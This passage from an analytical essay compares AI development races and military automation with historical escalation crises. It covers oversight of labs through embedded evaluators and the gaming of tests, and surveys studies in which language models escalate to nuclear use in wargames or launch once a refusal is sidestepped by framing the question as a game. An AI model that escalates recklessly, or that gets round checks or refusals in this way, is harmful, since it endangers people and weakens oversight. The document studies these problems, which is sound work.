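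But the rival may believe the same thing about itself. Both companies would then keep going, and at least one would be wrong about who is more careful. The argument also assumes that a company's decision to compete doesn't affect how its rivals behave. Suppose the company has an even chance of winning, and racing gives a 70 percent chance of a good result, compared with 60 percent if it withdraws. If its presence makes everyone hurry and lowers the chance of a good result by 15 points whichever company wins, racing gives only a 55 percent chance, and withdrawing is better.

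The critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) challenges that second assumption in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by racing toward superintelligence, Anthropic induces others to do the same. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the way Amodei uses the prospect of more advanced Chinese AI to explain why his company must help the United States. On this view, companies choose to race and cite their rivals as the reason.

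The record gives the critics some support. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause before the situation it feared arose, then delayed a model anyway nine months later. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work for twelve days and remained a leading developer. As in 1914, the people in charge seem to have had more freedom to choose than they sometimes claimed. But these delays lasted only days or weeks, so they don't show that a company could stop for a year and keep its staff, its investors and its influence over how others build AI.

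Amodei thinks that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He says that many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this strategy works better for the company in front, but that staying in front accelerates the whole field.

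His main evidence is his own account of recruitment, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered in order to please Anthropic. The accord offers some independent support, since it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators less than a month after Anthropic committed to them. But hosting evaluators sets a company back much less than falling behind its rivals. Under its own policy, Anthropic promises to try to match a rival's better precaution only when the cost is similar or lower, so a race to the top will probably spread precautions that are easy to adopt more readily than it spreads delays.

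### Are America and China in the same race?

Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, leaving room for several more delays of the same length.

Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. They propose that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

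Their plan treats China's intentions as something to find out, while the usual case for racing assumes it knows them. The two countries may want different things. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories, hospitals and armed forces can tolerate being some months behind in the most advanced models, since it can still use slightly older ones, but one that expects the first superintelligence to bring lasting dominance can't. If only one of the two countries expects that, it could spend years racing a country that is pursuing something else, much as the United States built missiles around 1960 to match a Soviet force that did not exist.

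But Soviet leaders later built the missiles that Americans had feared. Even if the Chinese government isn't racing toward superintelligence today, it could start if it saw the United States getting close, and it would have less catching up to do if it had stayed close behind.

### AI development on the seven features

The table rates AI development in late 2026 on the features used earlier to compare 1914, the arms races, the panics and Cuba. These ratings are as rough as the earlier ones.

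| Feature | Between American developers | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going first | Some | Some |
| Too little time to decide | Weak | Weak |
| Plans fixed in advance | Weak | Weak |
| Tight coupling | Some | Weak |
| Poor knowledge of rivals' intentions | Strong | Strong |
| Steps that cannot be undone | Some | Some |
| No outside authority | Some | Strong |

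Being first brings customers, staff and attention, but so far competitors have caught up within months. Companies can still take weeks to decide, and Anthropic postponed a major training run to the following year, which nobody in 1914 could have done with a mobilization. A developer can easily undo a pause but not the theft of a model's weights, and losing control of a very capable model might be permanent. The American government can bind every developer in the country, but the accord relies on their consent.

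The right-hand column nearly matches the earlier ratings of the missile race, and neither column looks much like July 1914. That is mildly reassuring because the missile race lasted long enough for governments to discover their mistakes and negotiate limits.

METR's findings suggest that the comparison may not hold for long. The ratings most likely to change are those for the reward for going first and the time to decide, two of the three features that were strong in every case that escaped control. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, AI will advance further and further during six months of negotiation. The reward for going first will also look stronger if officials come to expect the lead to be permanent.

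### Brakes, and how anyone could check them

Safety frameworks have influenced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI. Amodei wants a federal law that also requires risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and lets the government block the training, internal use or release of a dangerous model. In October, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

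A law would solve much of the problem the companies describe, because it would slow them all at once, as the bank holiday of August 1914 made every bank wait. Deciding what the law should limit is the difficult part.

One option is to require each developer to show that a model is safe before developing it further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documents for every frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in these industries. An official deciding whether to accept one would often have to make a judgment that a company could dispute.

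Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Chips are physical objects, so counting them is far easier than judging arguments. But a company can run experiments on the same chips it uses to serve customers, so an inspector would have to know what each chip was doing as well as how many there were.

OpenAI suggests basing shared limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicted better would score lower. Perplexity is convenient for comparing models if they are all tested on the same text and none of them has trained on it. It doesn't measure whether a model will follow instructions. A company could also submit one model for testing while its researchers used another.

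Waiting periods have a similar weakness, because only people inside Anthropic can see whether its staff leave a new model out of their research for 14 days. Amodei therefore considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, though Silicon Valley Bank failed despite being supervised.

METR's work at Anthropic suggests how this would go. The group took no payment, reported an acceleration that the company might have preferred to play down, and publicly disagreed with part of the company's risk report. But METR's access was limited, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers." That reason has some merit, because publishing research secrets could speed up the race.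 But without the evidence, competitors, who most need convincing before they slow down too, have to take METR's word for much of what it saw.

An official inspection agency could get around this by examining the secrets of every American company and publishing only whether each had complied. Such an agency could inspect developers in both the United States and China only if both governments let it in. Satellites can photograph a data center, as they once photographed missile silos, but the images don't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training the next model.

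## Automated weapons and AI advice in military crises

A commander whose weapons pick their own targets may have less than a second to stop them, whereas AI companies can take weeks to decide whether to delay a model. In Foreign Policy (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who also worked at the Pentagon, warned of a "flash war", in which two sides' automated weapons set each other off faster than people can intervene. He took the idea from flash crashes in automated stock markets.

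Altmann and Sauer (2017) worked out the argument in more detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They used a Pentagon definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some air defenses have long been able to do this, because missiles and mortar shells arrive too fast for people to react. But those weapons sit on the ground or on ships and shoot at incoming objects. Altmann and Sauer were more worried about swarms of drones that could roam freely and attack vehicles, buildings and people.

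Removing the human operator gives a weapon a military advantage. Sending a picture to an operator and an order back takes time, and an enemy can jam the radio link, so a swarm of autonomous weapons should beat one that has to wait for orders. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would leave lethal decisions to people but might reconsider if it faced a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are."

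### One exchange, rule by rule

Suppose two countries, North and South, each keep fifty armed drones over a disputed strait. Programmers on both sides have given their drones the same four rules:

1. If a camera sees what looks like a missile launch, point a targeting radar at the drone it came from.
2. For every enemy radar pointed at the swarm, point two at the enemy.
3. If more than ten enemy radars are pointed at the swarm, fire.
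4. If enemy missiles are in the air, fire at the enemy's drones and at the ship that directs them.

Each rule is reasonable. Pointing a radar prepares a defense without hurting anyone, and answering one radar with two shows the enemy that an attack would bring losses. A swarm that waits while more than ten radars are aimed at it may not survive to shoot back, and sinking the enemy's ship would stop it from sending more drones.

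One afternoon the sun glints off the sea, and a Northern camera registers a launch. Each reaction takes a fifth of a second.

| Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | North points 1 radar |
| 0.2 | South points 2 |
| 0.4 | North points 4 |
| 0.6 | South points 8 |
| 0.8 | North points 16 |
| 1.0 | South fires |
| 1.2 | North fires at South's drones and its ship |

South fires first, although all its equipment has worked correctly. A missile might reach the Southern ship in a minute, which is long enough for the crew to read the alert but too short to find out that sunlight caused it.

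The second rule causes most of the escalation. If each side answered one radar with one of its own, the count would stay at one and nobody would fire. But if only South did so, the count would still double each time North replied, and South would fire after 1.8 seconds instead of 1.0. As in Richardson's equations, the outcome depends on the product of the two sides' reactions, so one side's moderation may only slow the escalation. Requiring an officer's permission to fire wouldn't save South either, because its drones would keep answering with radars and North would fire at 1.2 seconds.

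South could have prevented the clash on its own by programming its drones to ignore a single radar, although it would then have lost a few of them in a real attack. But once the exchange begins, it is too late for either side to change its rules, just as it was too late to change the German railway timetable in August 1914.

### How far the comparison with markets goes

Altmann and Sauer give a less serious example of the same mechanism. In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and within weeks raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually noticed the price.

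The textbook, the Flash Crash of 2010 and the invented clash all involve programs that follow sensible rules and that nobody has tested together. They differ mainly in who can stop the programs. The Chicago exchange could halt all trading in the contract for five seconds, but, as Altmann and Sauer point out, no authority above the two countries can switch off both swarms. A country can build a circuit breaker into its own weapons, but it loses if the breaker trips while the enemy's weapons keep firing.

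Trading programs also interact every day, and small crashes are common enough for firms and regulators to learn from them. Rival armed forces, by contrast, hide their software from each other, so their swarms might interact properly for the first time during a crisis.

Other differences are more reassuring. A trading firm earns nothing while its programs are idle, but an air force can keep its drones on the ground or well away from the enemy's. Only weapons already in place can react within seconds, because armies and fleets take longer to move. After the first clash, people would probably have at least minutes, and perhaps days, to decide whether to continue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Scharre raises the flash war as a question rather than a prediction.

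The reassurance is weaker if the drones threaten nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer suggest that swarms could attack antennas, sensors or the vehicles that carry nuclear missiles. Even if such an attack had little chance of disarming a country, its leaders might fear that they were about to lose their ability to retaliate. Cheap swarms that can attack from many directions at once are also hard to defend against, which increases the advantage of using them first.

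### What happened with earlier machines

In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched five missiles, as Rodriguez recounts in the introduction to the same interview. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning on, but he correctly reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. That is hard to know, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, though they would have had only minutes.

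Petrov had good reason to doubt the alarm, because a real surprise attack would presumably involve far more than five missiles. Attacks are also so rare that even an excellent warning system's alarms will usually be false. Suppose a system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. Then about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. Engineers could build this knowledge into a program, but they have no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on. Horowitz notes that they would have to use simulated ones, so nobody could be sure how it would perform.

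The same arithmetic helps to explain two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to FlightGlobal, Patriot batteries, which the US Army uses to shoot down missiles, destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriots had mistaken one aircraft for a ballistic missile and the other for a missile that homes in on radars.

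The Patriot batteries worked largely automatically, and the army had trained their crews to trust the software. That training would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while the coalition's own aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have flagged about four friendly aircraft along with the nine real missiles. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine missiles.

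The Patriots also stopped at least eight of the nine missiles, and probably all of them. The Board blamed other problems besides automation. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in exercises for years, and a battery often had little contact with other units. But the Board wanted operators to have more control, so it evidently thought that having people present had not been enough.

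A third incident resembled the start of a flash war. A Patriot battery's radar targeted an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Both were on the same side, so their commanders could sort out the mistake. If they had belonged to rival countries in a crisis, the country operating the battery would have had good reason to think it was under attack.

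RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) explored a military crisis through a wargame in which players decided how much autonomy to give their automated weapons. The weapons' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also made their weapons more or less autonomous to show resolve, which resembles the competition in risk taking that Schelling described. The report warns that machines will probably be worse than people at recognizing human signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. A single game is weak evidence about how often unintended escalation would happen. Its most useful result may be that players changed the settings to show resolve, because this suggests that governments could choose a dangerous setting on purpose.

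Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, found some evidence that automating a nuclear threat makes it more effective. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening Britain and its allies with nuclear weapons. In some versions a computer would launch the weapons automatically if the allies crossed a line, and in others a person would decide. People tended to find the automated threat more believable, or were more willing to give in to it, although the results were not consistent across the three surveys. A government that wants to make an opponent back down therefore has a motive to give up some control. But the tactic could backfire, because the automated threat also made the public more willing to spend on defense.

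### How automation could steady a crisis

Horowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks much of the literature assumes that armed forces will behave foolishly. Commanders want weapons that work, and leaders don't like to limit their own options, least of all over nuclear weapons. People also make deadly mistakes, particularly when tired or angry. He also thinks AI could make a crisis safer in some ways.

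Software that recognizes a missile launch sooner gives leaders longer to think. A missile can arrive ten to thirty minutes after launch, so even two extra minutes would help. The main objection is automation bias, the tendency to stop looking for errors in a machine that is usually right. A leader who gains two minutes may not use them to question the warning, and an officer in Petrov's position may be less inclined to doubt a system with a better record than Oko's.

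Automation could also make retaliation more certain. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for this purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz write that, once turned on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it gave launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In principle, a leader who trusts such a system can wait when a warning is uncertain, because the country could still retaliate if he were killed.

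Schelling's formula for surprise attack shows why waiting would be safer and how that benefit could disappear. Assured retaliation might raise the value of being struck first from −6 to 0. In the earlier example, that change raised the suspicion of attack a state could tolerate without striking first from 20 to 50 percent. But AI may also help a state find its enemy's missile launchers and submarines. If this raises the value of striking first from 8 to 9.5 while the value of being struck first stays at 0, the tolerable level of suspicion falls back to 20 percent.

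Horowitz doubts that AI will make nuclear forces easy to find. An attacker would have to track all the mobile launchers across a large country at once and hit them before they moved. Submarines are even harder to find, because small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. He expects countries that trust their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, and countries that doubt it to take more. The behavior of the most vulnerable nuclear power therefore matters more than the average level of caution. A state that expects to lose its leaders and missiles in the first hour has the strongest reason to automate and probably has the least money for testing.

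The last argument for automation is that the first clash need not kill anyone. A government that loses a drone has no dead pilots to avenge, so it can more easily decide not to retaliate. But governments may also be more willing to send a drone because no pilot is at risk. Altmann and Sauer say that wargames support this, and RAND concludes that crewed weapons may deter better. In May 2025 India answered drones that apparently came from Pakistan by striking air defense radars, where people work. So drones may make each step less deadly while making governments willing to take more steps.

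### Language models play nuclear crises

Armed forces can also use AI to draft assessments and suggest what to do, which leaves the decision with people. Researchers have put language models in simulated crises to see what they would recommend. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight imaginary countries over two weeks. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated, sometimes suddenly, and none calmed the situation over the course of a game. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training on human feedback. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

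In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with better models, though companies have since released stronger ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they would do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a score, with a maximum of 1,000, but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

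| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets in the area of fighting, while a strategic strike would hit the enemy's homeland. Eight of the thirty options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The models' mildest choice was to return to their starting position, which they did about 7 percent of the time. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

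GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. The median of its highest score per game rose from 175, about the level of nuclear posturing, without a deadline to 900 with one. It lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline but won three quarters of the games that had one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn, describing it as "strictly limited to military targets".

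This result may reflect differences between the scenarios as well as the deadlines. Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline, and one of the scenarios with a deadline was about the survival of a regime. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the deadlines are the more likely explanation. The samples are also small. GPT-5.2 appeared six times without a deadline and eight times with one, counting a game against itself as two appearances.

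Two of the three all-out wars are on GPT-5.2's record, but it started neither deliberately. Payne's rules sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a disobeyed order. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini chose the third war itself, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The accidents still matter for judging GPT-5.2, because a player that escalates to just short of all-out war leaves no room for a mistake.

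### Asking once or playing for weeks

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 short scenarios written by experts. About half of the scenarios were on escalation. In these, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 percent of the time, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

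These rates are far lower than Payne's partly because they count single answers, while he counted games in which something happened at least once. A model with a 5 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in 64 percent of twenty-turn games. Payne's games also included an opponent who retaliated. A benchmark question has no next turn, so the model never has to respond to the consequences of its advice.

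Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order. On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, so an official who asks once could mistake a chance result for the model's consistent answer. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the prompt included sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

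Changes to a model's prompt or settings can also make it less likely to escalate. Elbaum and Panter reran a simplified version of the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling it to think about ways to reduce tension lowered its average escalation score by 57 percent. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature.

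That goes further than a test of one small model can support. Even with the calming instruction, tension rose over the two weeks of the game, though less than without it. A one-sentence instruction can also make a model more aggressive. For example, a military staff that wants to bomb something could ask for options that show resolve, and would probably get them.

### From a game to real advice

Models may treat a game differently from a real decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. When the same choice was presented as a move in an academic game, all nine models tested took part, and five launched in most cases even when they were already winning.

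Touchent's game made launching attractive. The enemy had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, and Touchent wrote in the instructions that the leadership expected to win and didn't mention civilians. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate in the scenario where it was already ahead fell from 93 to 37 percent when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese instead of English. A launch rate that depends this much on the language of the reasoning is a poor guide to what a model would advise in an actual crisis.

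A player who was losing on the last turn of Payne's games also risked little by making a desperate gamble, because the game ended before it could face any later consequences. Real leaders would have to live with the result. A high rate of nuclear use in a game therefore doesn't show how often a model would recommend nuclear use to a president.

The absence of concessions from the models in Payne's study may be more informative. A president is unlikely to follow a recommendation to start a nuclear war just because a computer made it, but he may not notice that an option is missing from the list, as the British officer of 1903 overlooked the possibility that neither side would build a railway. In October 1962, an adviser with the habits of Payne's models might have left out the trade of missiles that ended the Cuban crisis. Before using a model for advice, a government could easily check whether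 it includes a reasonable concession among its options without being asked for one.

Human advisers don't always suggest concessions either, and a model could have been useful to Kennedy if it had produced arguments against his military chiefs' advice. But Kennedy knew his generals and could weigh their advice accordingly. A language model's advice may sound neutral even when it depends partly on how a staff officer phrased the question.

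### Rules on human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. American policy from 2022 promises a "human in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as for the launch order itself.

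These are declarations, and no inspectors check whether they are kept. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is still in the loop, as the Patriot crews were. None of the declarations requires leaders to have enough time, or an independent source of information, to disagree with the recommendation.

The rules for weapons in general are looser. Horowitz, writing in spring 2026, points to voluntary measures, above all the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which sixty countries have endorsed. He suggests adding an Autonomous Incidents Agreement between rivals, modeled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, so they could exchange information about how they deploy autonomous weapons. This could help governments explain a clash afterward, but it would not stop drones that react within a fifth of a second.

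Altmann and Sauer want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons, as governments banned blinding lasers in 1995 without banning other lasers. Talks reached the United Nations in 2013, and by 2017 nineteen governments had called for a ban. The hard part is checking compliance. Inspectors can count battleships and photograph missile silos, but a drone that needs an operator's permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference could be a software setting that a government could change before an inspection.

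They propose installing a tamper-resistant recorder in each weapon to store its sensor data and its operators' orders. After a suspicious attack, other countries could demand the recording. This could expose a violation only after it had happened, but that risk might deter some governments. The same recorder could help to end a flash war. In the invented clash, North could show South the moment when its camera misidentified sunlight as a missile, if South was willing to look at the recording and believe it.

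### Military systems on the seven features

The table applies the same seven features to two military cases. In the first, two opposing swarms have authority to fire, as in the example. In the second, nuclear powers in a confrontation use AI for warning and advice but leave the decision to people.

| Feature | Opposing swarms | Nuclear powers with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for going first | Strong | Some |
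| Too little time to decide | Strong | Some |
| Plans fixed in advance | Strong | Some |
| Tight coupling | Strong | Some |
| Poor knowledge of rivals' intentions | Strong | Strong |
| Steps that cannot be undone | Some | Strong |
| No outside authority | Strong | Strong |

The swarms act as fast as the Flash Crash unfolded, and, as with the powers of 1914, nobody above them can call a halt. Their ratings are closer to those for 1914 than the ratings for AI development or any of the other earlier cases are. They rate lower on irreversible steps because a country can replace a drone but not a ship's crew. These ratings describe what could happen if governments gave swarms this much freedom and placed them close together, and they could decide against either.

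The ratings in the right-hand column match the earlier ones for Cuba, except that a nuclear launch is harder to undo than a blockade. AI could raise or lower the other ratings. Earlier warning and more reliable retaliation would reduce the pressure to act, while better submarine tracking or a rival's decision to automate would increase it.

How a government reacts in the first hour after a clash would matter as much as any of this. Kennedy held back when the Soviets shot down an American plane over Cuba. A leader whose ship has just sunk would be under more pressure, and would have to consider that the other side's drones may have fired without a human order.
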